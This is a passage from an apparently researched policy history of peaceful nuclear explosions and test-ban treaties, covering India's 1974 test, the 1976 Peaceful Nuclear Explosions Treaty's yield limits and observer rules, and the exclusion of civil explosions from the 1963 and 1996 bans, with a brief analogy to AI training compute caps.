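Even under a ban on diagnostic instruments, the device's owner could estimate the yield from its seismometers and the size of the cavity. Treaty verification can provide a better estimate. Under the 1976 treaty, the party carrying out an explosion had to report its results, and observers at the larger group explosions could measure each charge with electrical equipment placed nearby. A crew preparing a cavity for gas would also have to drill back into it, and chemists could then analyse debris in the hardened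 salt to estimate how well the nuclear fuel had burned. A ban on instruments would therefore deny a lot of information to an experienced laboratory with detailed questions, but much less to a newcomer that mainly wanted to know whether its device worked.

### Looking inside the charge

If inspectors could open the device before it was lowered into the hole, they might be able to confirm that its design was old. The two sides had tried this idea early in the test-ban talks, according to the National Academies' *Nuclear Test Bans*. They would have allowed peaceful explosions if the other side could inspect the device's internal design and make sure that the explosion was not a weapon development test. Supporters of Plowshare saw that this rule would effectively end their programme, because neither government was likely to agree to the inspection in practice.

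The obstacle was what governments would accept, not physics. The United States and the Soviet Union both knew how to build hydrogen bombs, so each could have shown the other an obsolete design without giving much away. But an obsolete design might have produced too much fallout for excavation, while a modern low-fallout one would have revealed some of the laboratory's best work. A worldwide treaty would have been harder still, because inspectors from states without nuclear weapons would have learned how to build the device they were inspecting. Inspectors would also have needed records of earlier tests to confirm that a design was old, and secrecy could have kept those records from them.

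Even a successful inspection would have answered only part of the objection. An inspector who recognised an old design could report that the explosion was not testing a new one, but the owner would still learn whether the old design worked after years in storage.

### Could any rule deny the benefit?

Plowshare's supporters proposed giving each side a quota of peaceful tests or projects. Shots under a quota are easy to count, and the quota limits the total benefit, but it doesn't limit what a government learns from each shot. The National Academies report that people in the American government recognised that a quota was contrary to the goal of a comprehensive ban.

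American negotiators tried another approach in Moscow in 1963, proposing that the parties could allow atmospheric explosions for peaceful purposes by unanimous approval. The Soviet delegation objected, and the Americans dropped the idea after securing clauses on amending the treaty and withdrawing from it. This rule would have let a suspicious government block any project without helping it find out whether the project had military value.

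The most thorough attempt to separate the two came between 1974 and 1976. According to the State Department, American and Soviet negotiators worked hard to find a way to allow single civil explosions above 150 kilotons without also providing the weapons benefits that the 1974 treaty was meant to deny, but they found none. This is good evidence for the fourth premise, because the two governments knew more about nuclear explosives than anyone else, and the Soviet government had a reason to want a solution, since it still planned to dig a canal with nuclear explosives.

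However, the same negotiators allowed civil explosions below 150 kilotons. They could not distinguish the technologies there either, but it mattered less because each side could legally test weapons up to that size, so a civil explosion gave it little that a weapon test would not. A complete ban prohibits all weapon tests, so any weapons benefit from a civil explosion becomes an advantage over states that conduct no explosions. Schmalberger concludes that a comprehensive ban would have to cover peaceful explosions or risk losing its value.

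A nuclear power that fired an old design every few years, without instruments, might gain very little military benefit. The National Research Council's *The Comprehensive Nuclear Test Ban Treaty* (2012) found that the United States and the other nuclear-weapon states could maintain their arsenals under a moratorium, and that Russia and China had modernised theirs. If established nuclear powers can do that without any explosions, an occasional civil one is unlikely to help them much. But the promoters wanted hundreds of explosions, many with specially developed charges, and an exemption broad enough to allow those would have allowed a far larger military benefit.

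### A 100-kiloton shot in a salt dome

Suppose a state fires one 100-kiloton charge in a salt dome, more than a kilometre down, and says it is making a cavity to store natural gas. The claim is plausible, because a 15-kiloton explosion at Orenburg made a 50,000-cubic-metre cavity that the gas industry used. If volume grows in proportion to yield, 100 kilotons would make a cavity of about 330,000 cubic metres, roughly 85 metres across if spherical. The yield might still raise questions, since most Soviet civil charges were far smaller.

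The table sets out what each kind of check could establish.

| Check | What it would reveal | What it would leave open |
|---|---|---|
| Distant seismometers | The time and place; in principle, that the source was an explosion, because the first ground motion is outward in every direction; an approximate yield | The design and purpose of the device; whether several charges went off almost together |
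| Site visit before and during the shot | The salt, the depth and any pipelines; the number of holes; visible recording equipment; a closer yield, if observers can measure the shock wave nearby | The inside of the sealed charge |
| Later use of the cavity | Whether gas moves in and out over the years; whether the volume fits the declared yield | Whether the shot also gave its owner weapons data |

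None of these checks would show whether the device was a new design, an altered old one or a standard warhead. They also would not show what the engineers wanted to learn or whether they learned it. Even if the state stored gas in the cavity for 30 years, the explosion could still have served as a useful weapon test.

An unused cavity would also prove little. Cavities made for storage can fail, as some did at Astrakhan, and a failed one could look just like one that nobody ever meant to use.

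A further danger, which Schmalberger mentions, is that a state could use a large empty cavity to muffle the shaking from a later small weapon test. The National Academies report calculations that this could weaken the seismic signal by a factor of 100 or more. At a factor of 100, a one-kiloton test would look like a ten-ton explosion. Inspectors could guard against this by visiting regularly to check that gas still fills the cavity, but their visits could not undo what the state had learned from the original explosion.

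The 1976 treaty would have required little checking of explosions between 100 and 150 kilotons. Observers would have come only if both sides agreed that they were needed. This was reasonable for two governments that could lawfully test weapons of that size.

### Explosions as a service: Article V of the NPT

The Non-Proliferation Treaty barred states without nuclear weapons from having even a nuclear device for digging a harbour, because that device would also be a bomb. Article V was meant to make up for this by having the nuclear-weapon states provide peaceful explosions as a service.

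The supplier would have brought the nuclear device, kept control of it and fired it, whether the customer made the request directly or through an international body. The customer would have got a harbour, but no device, no design for one and no team that had built one.

This was a sensible answer to the spread of nuclear weapons, but the supplier would still have fired its own device and kept whatever it learned. A busy service would have given the supplier more opportunities to fire devices, with customers helping to pay. This hardly mattered in 1968, when the nuclear powers could already test underground as much as they liked, but it would matter a great deal under a test ban that applied to them too.

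The service never became a working arrangement. Neither superpower fired a civil charge in another country, and the American plan for a harbour in Western Australia ended at the study stage. In the 1976 agreement, both governments promised to keep fulfilling their Article V obligations and to keep the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) informed, and its rules also covered any explosions they might carry out abroad. According to Schmalberger, the 1990 NPT review conference noted that no nuclear-weapon state had an active programme of peaceful explosions. China appealed to Article V again in the test-ban talks of the 1990s.

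### India's explosion of May 1974

India refused to join the NPT, so the treaty's ban on nuclear explosives did not bind it. But it had promised its suppliers that it would use what they provided for peaceful purposes.

Canada agreed in 1955 to supply India with a research reactor, later called CIRUS, which started up in July 1960. According to the Nuclear Museum, CIRUS produced most of the plutonium for the 1974 test. The United States supplied heavy water, which slows neutrons so that they split uranium more easily. Some of the uranium absorbs neutrons and turns into plutonium, which a plant at Trombay, near Bombay, could separate from the used fuel. Weapon designers want plutonium from fuel that has spent only a short time in a reactor. Firstpost's *US was wary of India's nuclear programme even in 1960s* reports that Canadian experts told American diplomats that India had irradiated fuel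 lightly enough to produce such plutonium, and could make up to 12 kilograms a year.

The agreement with Canada required India to ensure that the reactor and its products served "peaceful purposes only", according to Abraham and Ramana. The American contract of 16 March 1960 said that the heavy water was for "research into and the use of atomic energy for peaceful purposes". Neither clause mentioned explosions, and the arrangements for checking compliance were lax, according to the National Security Archive's *The Nixon Administration and the Indian Nuclear Program, 1972-1974* (2011).

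By 1970 the suppliers had seen the gap. In its September cable, the State Department told the embassy to consider a high-level approach to the Indian government. On 16 November the United States warned India in writing that it would not regard the use of CIRUS plutonium in a peaceful explosive, whatever the project, as a peaceful use of atomic energy under the contract. At about the same time the Canadian prime minister, Pierre Trudeau, warned India not to use Canadian plutonium in any kind of nuclear device. According to the National Security Archive, India replied that it was free to use nuclear technology "for any peaceful purposes", and it counted explosives among them. The governments knew more than three years before the test that they read the word "peaceful" differently, and they left the disagreement unresolved.

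According to George Perkovich, an authority on the Indian programme whom the archive quotes, intensive work on the components began in the spring of 1972. He conjectures that Prime Minister Indira Gandhi approved the final preparations that September.

The explosion took place in the Thar Desert at eight in the morning on 18 May 1974. According to *Telegram 6591 From the Embassy in India to the Department of State*, India's foreign secretary, Kewal Singh, told the American chargé d'affaires, David Schneider, two hours later that India had fired an implosion device, in which conventional explosives squeeze the nuclear material together, more than 100 metres underground. Singh said the purpose was to keep up with technology for mining and earth-moving, and that India remained absolutely opposed to military uses. Schneider replied that the American government would be shocked, because it did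 not believe that anyone could distinguish peaceful explosions from military ones. India gave the yield as 12 kilotons, but Atomic Archive's *The Peaceful Explosion* gives about 8 as more likely and notes that the device was not a deliverable weapon.

#### India's defence of the label

That year T. N. Kaul, the Indian ambassador in Washington, sent out a booklet called *India's War on Want* (a copy is in the *Kaul, T.N* folder at the Gerald R. Ford Presidential Library). It lists peaceful uses for nuclear explosions, such as opening mines, diverting rivers and burning deep coal underground to make gas, and compares the technology to a knife, which can kill but which a surgeon can use to heal. It points out that the underground test released no fallout and complied with the 1963 treaty. It adds that Indian leaders had promised since independence to keep atomic energy peaceful, that the military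 had no part in atomic research, and that the test had cost less than half a million dollars.

Most of this concerns intentions. Even if every word about them was true, the device showed that India could make a nuclear explosive, and a later government could use the same knowledge for weapons. The comparison with the knife supports this point, since a surgeon's knife can also be used as a weapon. The booklet is also misleading when it describes the technology and materials as 100 per cent Indian, since the reactor came from Canada and the heavy water from the United States.

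The complaint about unequal treatment is stronger. In July 1974, less than two months after the Indian test, the United States and the Soviet Union signed a treaty with a special provision for peaceful explosions, which the booklet quotes. The United States was telling India that such explosions were weapon tests while reserving the right to carry them out itself. A logical reply was that the superpowers already had nuclear weapons and could lawfully test them, so a civil exemption gave them little new, whereas it gave India its first bomb design. But this reply depends on the inequality India was objecting to.

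India also proposed a remedy in the booklet, a test ban that would allow peaceful explosions only under international rules that applied to every country. In June, Gandhi told the American ambassador that she would support a test ban that included everyone and did not discriminate, followed by a treaty on the supervision of peaceful explosions, according to the State Department's *Telegram 8150 From the Embassy in India to the Department of State* (1974). Such an arrangement would have met the complaint about fairness, but whoever fired the charges could still have learned about weapons, and more states would have had that opportunity.

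#### What the explosion was for

Foreign Policy's *Dateline New Delhi* (1986) argues that India insisted on calling its bomb a peaceful device because it had promised to use the reactor and heavy water only for peaceful purposes. This legal motive is probably part of the explanation, but officials hadn't made up the idea after the test. Schneider's *Indian Nuclear Explosion* (1974), a second cable from the day of the test, reviewed earlier Indian statements and found "no dissimulation" in the record. In May 1973 Gandhi had spoken openly of studying the ecological and geological aspects of nuclear explosives.

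India had other motives too. In its first assessment, included in the State Department's *India's Nuclear Explosion* (1974), the embassy cited domestic politics and a wish to be taken seriously, although it had no inside knowledge of the decision. According to a telegram from the Hungarian mission to the UN in Geneva, one purpose was to strengthen Gandhi's weak political position, and India had told the Soviet Union in advance.

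Raja Ramanna, who helped direct the development and testing of the device, told the Press Trust of India in 1997 that it was a bomb and that the test was not all that peaceful. Yet the National Security Archive finds that India made no basic decision to produce nuclear weapons until the 1980s. American intelligence analysts had wrongly judged in August 1974 that a secret weapons programme was likely. Gandhi may have been truthful when she said that she had no plan to build weapons, even though her scientists had built and tested what was in effect a weapon.

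*Ploughshares and Swords* (Sarkar 2022), a history of the Indian nuclear programme, suggests that the programme's leaders wanted its purpose to stay ambiguous. They pursued technology that could serve both civil and military ends, and the ambiguity helped them resist foreign controls and deflect criticism at home. After the 1974 test, India never used a nuclear explosion in a civil project, and its next nuclear explosions were the weapon tests of May 1998.

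#### How the suppliers responded

Canada reacted most strongly. It stopped providing reactor fuel and equipment and ended almost all nuclear cooperation with India. The Soviet Union filled the gap, which reduced some of the penalty's force. Soviet officials had tried to discourage the test but did not criticise it afterwards. Pakistan accused India of nuclear blackmail and cancelled a meeting of the two countries' foreign ministers.

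The United States was slower and more cautious, although it too restricted cooperation. In August 1974 an official wrote in the Atomic Energy Commission's *Staff Paper on NSSM 156* that India had apparently done exactly what it had been warned against in 1970. He saw a "compelling political need" to raise the matter, because other countries that might want a bomb were watching. But he advised waiting until India had given assurances about the Tarapur power station, which was under a separate agreement with the United States.

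Paul Leventhal (2005), in *CIRUS Reactor's Role in a U.S.-India Nuclear Agreement*, credits the exposure of the "secret" American role in supplying the heavy water with producing the U.S. Nuclear Non-Proliferation Act. "Secret" seems too strong, since the Atomic Energy Commission memo describes the supply as widely known in 1974. The act made American nuclear exports conditional on full-scope safeguards, which require inspections of all of a buyer's nuclear activities, not only its imported equipment. According to Artistes pour la Paix's *Canada's plutonium mishap in India was 50 years ago this week*, Canada and the United States also became founding members of the Nuclear Suppliers Group, in which exporting countries coordinate their rules.

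## How the 1976 treaty regulated peaceful explosions

The Threshold Test Ban Treaty of July 1974 limited American and Soviet weapon tests to 150 kilotons but left peaceful explosions to a later agreement. Until that agreement existed, civil explosions outside the weapon test sites had no size limit. A government could have tested a 500-kiloton warhead at another site by claiming that the explosion was meant to create a reservoir.

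Soviet officials may already have used a civil label to hide military work. In 1969 and 1970 they fired three charges of 31, 84 and 75 kilotons on the Mangyshlak Plateau, east of the Caspian Sea, and described them as experiments in making reservoirs. Nobody is known to have stored water in the craters. Nordyke cites unconfirmed newspaper reports that the real aim was to find a site for testing megaton weapons, and he thinks the history of Soviet testing fits that account. Large tests at Semipalatinsk risked damaging buildings in the nearby city, and in 1972 the Soviet military opened an Arctic site for large tests. Underground tests had no yield limit at the time of the Mangyshlak explosions, so the civil label could only have hidden their purpose. After a 1974 treaty set a limit for weapons tests, the label could also have been used to exceed it.

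The American government did not at first ask the Senate to approve the 1974 treaty. *Treaties on the Limitation of Underground Nuclear Weapon Tests* (1976), a booklet by the U.S. Arms Control and Disarmament Agency, explains that the government considered the treaty incomplete without rules for civil explosions. It says the American negotiators wanted to ensure that neither side could use civil explosions to gain weapons benefits denied by the 1974 treaty, and that each side could verify this. They also wanted the rules to be consistent with earlier treaties, especially the 1963 ban on explosions that send debris across a border.

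Talks on the PNE Treaty began in Moscow on 7 October 1974 and took six rounds over 18 months, according to FAS. Gerald Ford and Leonid Brezhnev signed it on 28 May 1976. The United States had carried out no civil explosions for several years and planned none, so in practice the rules would apply mainly to Soviet projects.

### Size limits and declarations

The treaty limited any single civil explosion to 150 kilotons, the same limit as for weapon tests. It needed a separate rule for groups of explosions, because digging a canal requires firing a row of charges almost together, and a distant seismometer registers only their total yield. The treaty text at FAS defines a group explosion as two or more explosions with no more than five seconds between one and the next, at points that can be linked by straight lines of up to 40 kilometres each. A group could total up to 1,500 kilotons, but if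 it exceeded 150 kilotons, the party firing it had to let the other side identify each explosion and measure its yield.

In Article III, the two governments also agreed to consider larger single explosions at some later time. This left open the possibility of using charges of up to 500 kilotons, which Soviet engineers had discussed, but allowing any larger single explosion would have required an amendment.

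Each government had to tell the other about a planned explosion at least 90 days before placing the charges, or 180 days if the total yield was above 100 kilotons. For even the smallest explosion, it had to declare the purpose, location, date, yield and type of rock. The type of rock mattered because the same yield shakes the ground differently in wet and dry rock, or in hard and soft rock, so a seismologist who doesn't know the geology can misjudge the yield. Two days before the explosion, the government carrying it out had to give the other the firing time to the nearest second. Within 90 days afterwards it had to report the actual time and yield, and the other government then had until a year after the explosion to ask questions.

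In an emergency, the protocol let a government give just 30 days' notice before placing the charges if their total yield did not exceed 100 kilotons. The 30-kiloton charge that closed the Urtabulak well would have qualified, although the well had burned for almost three years.

An agreed statement, dated 13 May 1976, dealt with two ways in which a civil project could serve a weapons laboratory:

- Development testing of a nuclear explosive was not a "peaceful application", and a government could do it only at a weapon test site.
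- Adding facilities, instruments or procedures that related only to weapon testing was not a peaceful application either.

Laboratories could still develop peaceful explosives. One that wanted a cleaner digging charge, as Livermore had in the 1960s, could fire its trial shots at the test site under the weapon-test limit. The restriction on instruments was weaker because it covered only those related "only" to weapons testing. A cable that measures yield is useful to a weapon designer, but an engineer working on a gas cavity can also claim to need it. At most civil explosions, no outsider would have been present to see what the crew had installed.

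The treaty also set up a Joint Consultative Commission, where the two governments could raise ambiguous events, discuss changes in technology and consider amendments. The commission could not rule on disputes. If the Soviet Union had said an explosion was meant to create a reservoir and the United States had said it was a weapon test, the two governments could only have discussed the disagreement there.

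Neither government could leave the PNE Treaty while the 1974 treaty on weapon tests remained in force. Otherwise, a government could have stayed in the 1974 treaty but left the PNE Treaty, and again been free to set off civil explosions of any size.

### Observers in 1976

Outside checking increased with the total yield a government planned. The table follows the protocol's text at FAS, and each row adds to the declarations in the rows above it.

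| Planned total yield | What the other side had to receive beforehand | Observers from the other side |
|---|---|---|
| Up to 50 kilotons | Purpose, place, date, yield and type of rock | None |
| 50 to 75 | Number, yield, depth and relative positions of the charges; intervals between them | None |
| 75 to 100 | Water table, rock layers, and the density, strength and other properties of the rock | None |
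| 100 to 150 | Facilities at the site and their purposes; a detailed map | Only if both governments agreed that the yield needed confirming; no right to measure it |
| 150 to 500 | No further category | By right, with equipment to measure each charge |
| 500 to 1,500 | No further category | By right, with a local network of seismometers as well |

The treaty limited each charge to 150 kilotons, so every explosion in the last two rows was a group of charges. A single charge never gave the other side an automatic right to send observers.

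The State Department explained to American allies that the checks were proportional to the opportunities for evasion. A large group of charges offered the most opportunity, because the shaking from ten declared charges might mask an undeclared eleventh. To detect any such charge, the visitors could set up seismometers within 15 kilometres of the charges, at as many stations as there were charges, plus five.

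The thresholds depended on the yield a government declared, so one intending to fire 200 kilotons could have declared 90 and avoided observers altogether. The State Department thought that distant seismometers, combined with the declared geology, would give adequate assurance against this. That seems reasonable when the real yield is more than twice the declared one. An explosion of 160 kilotons would have been harder to prove illegal, but it would have given the cheating side little beyond what the treaty already allowed.

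At the larger explosions, observers could examine rock samples from the holes, watch the crew lower and bury each charge, and keep the entrance to each hole in view until everyone left. They could travel within 10 kilometres of the charges to confirm that the surroundings were consistent with the declared purpose. But the protocol barred them from looking inside the canister that held the charge, and from seeing documents about its design or the equipment that fired it. Observers could therefore report whether the site had a canal project, but not whether its charges were a new type of warhead.

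The protocol also protected the host from spying. If the observers wanted a photograph, the host's staff took it with an instant camera that the observers had brought, and each side received a copy. The visiting side had to supply two identical sets of measuring equipment in sealed containers. The host chose which set the observers would use and could keep the other for up to 30 days after the explosion, long enough to take it apart and look for hidden sensors. The observers did not know which set the host would choose, so they could not tamper with either without risking discovery.

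The measurement relied on the shock wave that an explosion sends through the surrounding rock. Close to the charge, the position of the shock front at each moment depends mainly on the energy released and the kind of rock, so a larger explosion pushes the front farther in the same time. American observers could use an instrument called SLIFER, which has a cable in the same hole as the charge. The advancing shock crushes and shorts the cable, changing the frequency of a connected electrical circuit. Technicians use the changing frequency to work out how far the front has travelled, then calculate the yield. The material filling the hole had to be nearly as dense as the rock, because a gap would let the shock run ahead and distort the result. Because the method works within tens of metres of a charge, a separate instrument can measure each explosion in a group before the shocks from the others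 arrive.

### The 1990 protocol and the observers who never came

The two governments replaced the verification rules before the treaty entered into force in December 1990. Under the new protocol, each side could inspect the site of any explosion the other planned above 35 kilotons and measure the yield of any planned above 50, including a single shot. Observers could use a local seismometer network for group explosions above 150 kilotons, instead of 500. They could also install their own measuring cables, which the 1976 text had assigned to the host.

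The change in the measurement threshold suggests that the parties had come to trust distant seismometers less. Under the 1976 rules, a government could avoid observers by declaring just under 100 kilotons, and it would break the 150-kiloton limit if the explosion was about one and a half times the declared yield. Under the 1990 rules, it had to declare no more than 50 kilotons to avoid a yield measurement, so it would break the limit only if the explosion was more than three times the declared yield. A seismologist can detect the larger discrepancy much more easily.

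Other changes gave the observing side more control. A group of explosions totalling more than 150 kilotons could go ahead only if both governments had agreed on specific procedures for measuring it, so each nearly had a veto. The governments also had to agree on how to verify any explosion above 35 kilotons in a cavity larger than 20,000 cubic metres, because a large cavity muffles the explosion. The Orenburg gas store would have been big enough for this rule to apply.

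For small explosions, however, the 1990 protocol required less information than the 1976 one. A government had to declare an explosion's purpose, location and geology only if it was above 35 kilotons. Below that, the government had to give little more than notice of the firing time. Most Soviet civil charges had been smaller than 35 kilotons, so a similar programme, if revived, could have carried out most of its explosions without declaring their purpose. This makes sense if the negotiators mainly wanted to prevent explosions above 150 kilotons, since a small one was unlikely to exceed that limit. A treaty that allowed explosions because their purposes were civil would have needed a declaration for every one.

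No observer ever attended a civil explosion under these rules. The United States carried out its last civil explosion in 1973, and the Soviet Union carried out its last in September 1988, more than two years before the treaty entered into force.

Between 1976 and 1990, the United States and the Soviet Union both said they would respect the yield limit. *The Containment of Underground Nuclear Explosions* adds that both had to refrain from acts that would defeat the treaties' purpose, because neither had indicated that it would refuse to ratify them. Even so, neither country had a right to send observers to the other's explosions without an invitation. The United States had invited the Soviet Union to observe its Gnome explosion in 1961, but the Soviet Union declined.

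Observers would probably have made few visits even if the 1976 rules had been in force from the start, because almost all Soviet civil explosions were single shots, which observers could attend only with the host's consent.

When Ford signed the treaty, he called it a "historic milestone" because it provided for inspection on Soviet territory, according to the U.S. Department of State's *Editorial Note*. The Soviet Union had not accepted such inspection before, and its agreement shows that two hostile governments could settle on detailed access to each other's nuclear projects. But neither side ever used the provisions on a civil explosion, so there is no record of whether the instruments would have worked at a remote canal site or how the two sides would have handled a dispute over what the observers saw.

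### Ten charges for a canal

If the Soviet Union had planned to dig part of a canal with a row of ten 120-kiloton charges, each charge would have been below the 1976 treaty's limit of 150 kilotons for a single explosion. The total of 1,200 kilotons would also have been below the limit of 1,500 kilotons for a group.

The burial rule set a minimum depth in metres of 30 times the 3.4th root of the yield in kilotons, or about 131 metres for 150 kilotons and 123 for 120. Engineers would have buried excavation charges deeper than this anyway. *Estimates of the Nuclear Design Requirement for the Pechora-Kama Canal Project* (Nordyke, 1979) gives a multiplier of between 40 and 50 for such charges. At 43, the figure that matches the Chagan explosion, each 120-kiloton charge would lie about 176 metres down. Soviet engineers generally recommended a spacing of 1.3 times the depth, or about 229 metres,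 so ten charges would open a little over two kilometres of canal.

A second rule in the protocol's Article I makes sense only as a limit on the number of small charges in a large group. A group above 500 kilotons may include at most "five individual explosions, each of which has a planned yield not exceeding 50 kilotons". If this meant that such a group could have only five charges, all of 50 kilotons or less, its total could never exceed 250 kilotons. The treaty's limit of 1,500 would then be pointless, and so would the seismometer network for groups above 500. The limit on small charges probably exists because small explosions are hard to pick out among large ones. It does not forbid the canal project, whose charges are all larger than 50 kilotons.

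If the explosions' total yield had been above 500 kilotons, the Americans would have had the fullest observer rights. They could have sent up to 13 people to check the geology and up to 20 for the other tasks, and set up as many as 15 seismometer stations. They could have arrived 20 days before the crew began placing the charges and stayed for eight days after it was safe to return.

The measurement rules would also have affected the timing of the row. The protocol tied the interval between neighbouring explosions to the distance between them, so that one would not spoil the measurement of the other. At a spacing of 229 metres, each charge would have had to go off within about 30 milliseconds of the one before it. All ten would have exploded in less than three-tenths of a second, far too quickly for distant seismometers to measure them separately.

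The canal project might still have been illegal, because every civil explosion also had to comply with the 1963 treaty's ban on sending radioactive debris abroad. The burial rule could not guarantee compliance, since the Chagan charge lay about 50 metres deeper than the rule would have required and its debris still reached Japan. A charge has to break the surface to dig a canal, and ten charges would have released far more radioactive debris than one unless they were much cleaner. The 1963 treaty was therefore probably a bigger obstacle to the canal than the 1976 yield limits.

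The actual Soviet plan for the Pechora canal would have broken those limits too. Oleg Kedrovskiy, the programme's chief scientist, said in 1970 that the canal would take about 250 charges, in groups of up to 20 with a total yield of 3,000 kilotons. That was twice the treaty's later limit for a group. Soviet officials had also privately mentioned single charges of 40 to 500 kilotons.

Nordyke estimated how the canal might be built within the single-charge limit. He took the height of the ground along the route from a published Soviet profile and used American crater data to calculate how large a charge each stretch needed. For a channel with a cross-section of 5,000 square metres, the size Kedrovskiy had given, he estimated 391 charges of no more than 150 kilotons, assuming hard, dry rock. He concluded that, under most assumptions, the engineers would not need larger charges.

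But staying within the limit would have meant more drilling and probably more fallout. Nordyke thought the Soviet planners had probably chosen fewer, larger charges because that design was the cheapest and would release the least radioactivity. His result also depended on the sides of the channel staying fairly steep. If they settled to a slope of one in five, some stretches would need charges of 1,000 kilotons even for a channel of 2,000 square metres. The sides of the Taiga trench had slumped to an even gentler slope, though in wetter and softer ground than the rock on most of the route.

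### Why the treaty used equal limits

The 150-kiloton limit applied to both peaceful explosions and weapon tests, so there was no point in disguising a warhead test above the limit as canal digging. A 140-kiloton weapon test was already legal at Semipalatinsk, and calling it a canal explosion and firing it elsewhere would not have permitted a larger yield. A 300-kiloton explosion was illegal whatever its purpose. If the Americans had detected one outside the test sites, they would not have had to argue about what it was for.

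The negotiators had found no way to distinguish civil device technology from weapon technology, as the State Department told American allies. They settled for a rule that inspectors could apply by measuring an explosion's yield, without having to identify the device or its owner's motives.

The treaty still required every explosion to serve a peaceful purpose, and observers could check that the site matched the declaration. But a government that lied about the purpose of a 100-kiloton explosion would have gained only a weapon test that it could have held openly at its own test site.

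A civil label could still have brought some smaller advantages, including a larger total yield. Under the 1990 protocol to the weapon-test treaty (text at FAS), charges fired within a tenth of a second and inside a circle two kilometres across counted as one test, with a combined limit of 150 kilotons. A group of civil explosions could release ten times as much energy, but no single charge could be bigger than a legal weapon test, and a laboratory could have learned much the same from ten separate tests. Civil explosions were also exempt from the 1974 treaty's requirement that each side keep its weapon tests "to a minimum", but that requirement was weak because the treaty set no number.

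Under the 1976 rules, calling an explosion civil could also bring more scrutiny. The original protocol for weapon tests provided for data exchanges but not visits, whereas a large group of civil explosions brought foreign observers with measuring equipment. A government that wanted to hide something would therefore have been better off using its weapon test site. By 1990 the difference had narrowed, because weapon tests were also subject to inspection above 35 kilotons and yield measurement above 50.

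The 1976 treaty prevented a loophole by holding civil engineers to the same maximum charge size as weapon designers. Engineers got almost no special treatment, though they could work outside the test sites and fire charges in large groups. An AI training cap based on the same principle would limit a medical run to the same number of FLOP as any other run, which would not help a developer who needs more.

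The arrangement also relied on weapon tests of up to 150 kilotons remaining legal, and the American government knew this might change. The Arms Control and Disarmament Agency said the two treaties left open whether any rules for peaceful explosions could be consistent with a complete ban on weapon tests. When Ford sent both treaties to the Senate in July 1976, he said the United States would keep working towards such a ban and would have to ensure controls on peaceful explosions were consistent with it.

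## Why the Comprehensive Test Ban Treaty allowed no exemption

The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty (CTBT) of 1996 forbids "any nuclear weapon test explosion or any other nuclear explosion". The words after "or" rule out civil explosions. They come from the Limited Test Ban Treaty of 1963, where they replaced an exemption the United States had requested.

### The wording of 1963

American, British and Soviet delegations met in Moscow on 15 July 1963 to negotiate a ban on tests in the atmosphere, in outer space and under water. Both sides' first drafts would have allowed civil explosions. The American and British draft required the agreement of all the original parties. The Soviet draft forbade only weapon tests, and the British delegate, Lord Hailsham, pointed out that it therefore permitted civil explosions without anyone's approval. Averell Harriman, the chief American negotiator,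 described the exchange in a cable, *Telegram 186 from Moscow, July 17*.

Andrei Gromyko, the Soviet foreign minister, wanted the American clause removed. He argued that the treaty already left out underground explosions and that a second gap would lower its value in the eyes of the public. His objection did not come from a fear of secret weapon tests. He also said that each government could still decide for itself about civil explosions underground. Hailsham replied that this would not help with big engineering projects, because they would release debris into the air.

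Harriman said that Americans had high hopes for peaceful explosions, and that leaving them out would make it harder to win a two-thirds vote in the Senate. But his government cared more about a clause that would let it withdraw from the treaty, mainly in case China began testing. It had already told him to try to trade the exemption for the withdrawal clause, according to the editors' notes to Harriman's *Telegram From the Embassy in the Soviet Union*. On 19 July he offered to drop the exemption "with reluctance", according to the State Department's *Telegram 223 from Moscow, July 19*.

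Three days later Harriman said for the record that any party could raise civil explosions again by proposing an amendment. He mentioned the American idea of a new canal across Panama, and the canals and river reversal that the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, had described to him the day before. According to the State Department's *Telegram 271 from Moscow, July 22*, Gromyko agreed that the Soviet position applied to this treaty and did not prejudge the future.

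Even without the exemption, a ban on weapon tests alone would not have covered civil explosions. Washington had instructed Harriman to make clear that the basic ban applied to them too, and the phrase "or any other nuclear explosion" made this explicit. George Ball, the acting Secretary of State, later told President Kennedy that the treaty banned civil explosions because it was difficult to tell them from weapon tests "without additional controls", according to Atomic Archive's *Limited Test Ban Treaty (1963)*.

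Ball's explanation is incomplete. The United States had been willing to allow civil explosions in the atmosphere as long as it could veto each one, and it gave up that exemption to get a withdrawal clause. The difficulty of telling the two kinds of explosion apart explains why American officials wanted such broad wording once they had lost the veto, but not why the exemption failed.

The broad wording also worried Kennedy's advisers, who realised the day before the delegations initialled the treaty that its opponents might read "any other nuclear explosion" as forbidding the use of nuclear weapons in war. The State Department's *Memorandum of Conference With President Kennedy* records that Robert McNamara, the Secretary of Defense, thought a change of wording was worth two more days of talks. The delegation in Moscow thought changing the phrase would do more harm than keeping it, and it stayed.

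According to the Arms Control Association, Kennedy had wanted a complete ban, but underground explosions remained legal because the United States and the Soviet Union could not agree on how many on-site inspections it needed. Johnson (2009), a disarmament campaigner who followed the 1990s talks in Geneva, writes in *Unfinished Business*, a history of the CTBT, that the Soviet Union chose to set the inspection dispute aside and settle for a ban in three environments. The civil programmes of the next 25 years depended on that gap, although nobody had left it for the sake of gas wells or storage cavities.

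### What changes when the limit is zero

The 1976 treaty on peaceful explosions closed a loophole by giving each civil charge the same 150-kiloton limit as a weapon test. Under a complete ban, the limit for weapon tests is zero, so applying the same limit to civil explosions would ban them too. Any higher limit would make civil explosions the only legal way for designers to get test data, for example by firing a 100-kiloton charge in a salt dome.

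The negotiators of the 1990s argued over far smaller explosions than this. According to the Acronym Institute's *Comprehensive Test Ban Treaty* (1995), which Johnson wrote during the talks, the United States at first wanted to allow weapon tests with a nuclear yield equal to 1.8 kilograms of TNT. Russia wanted at least 10 tons and France reportedly 100 to 300 tons. In 1995 the American Defense Department pushed for 500 tons.

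France and the United States gave up these small tests in August 1995, and the other nuclear powers followed over the next nine months. A 10-kiloton civil explosion, an ordinary size in the Soviet programme, would have released 20 times as much energy as the largest test under discussion and more than five million times as much as the smallest. It would have been odd to ban such small tests for their weapons value and still allow a much larger explosion because its purpose was civil.

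### The Soviet offer of 1977

When the three governments next tried to negotiate a complete ban, the Americans and the Soviets had swapped positions on civil explosions. The United States had last carried one out in 1973, while the Soviet Union had a working programme. Leonard (2017), a thesis on President Carter's test-ban policy, quotes Carter's call for a five-year halt to all nuclear explosions, including "so-called 'peaceful'" ones. The Soviet Union had proposed a draft test ban at the United Nations in 1975, which the American and British governments criticised partly for its treatment of civil explosions.

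The talks began in earnest in Geneva on 3 October 1977. According to Johnson, John Edmonds, who led the British delegation, listed three disagreements of principle between the Soviet Union and the other two parties, the United States and Britain. They concerned how intrusive the inspections should be, whether the treaty had to wait for France and China to join, and civil explosions, which the Soviet Union did not want to ban.

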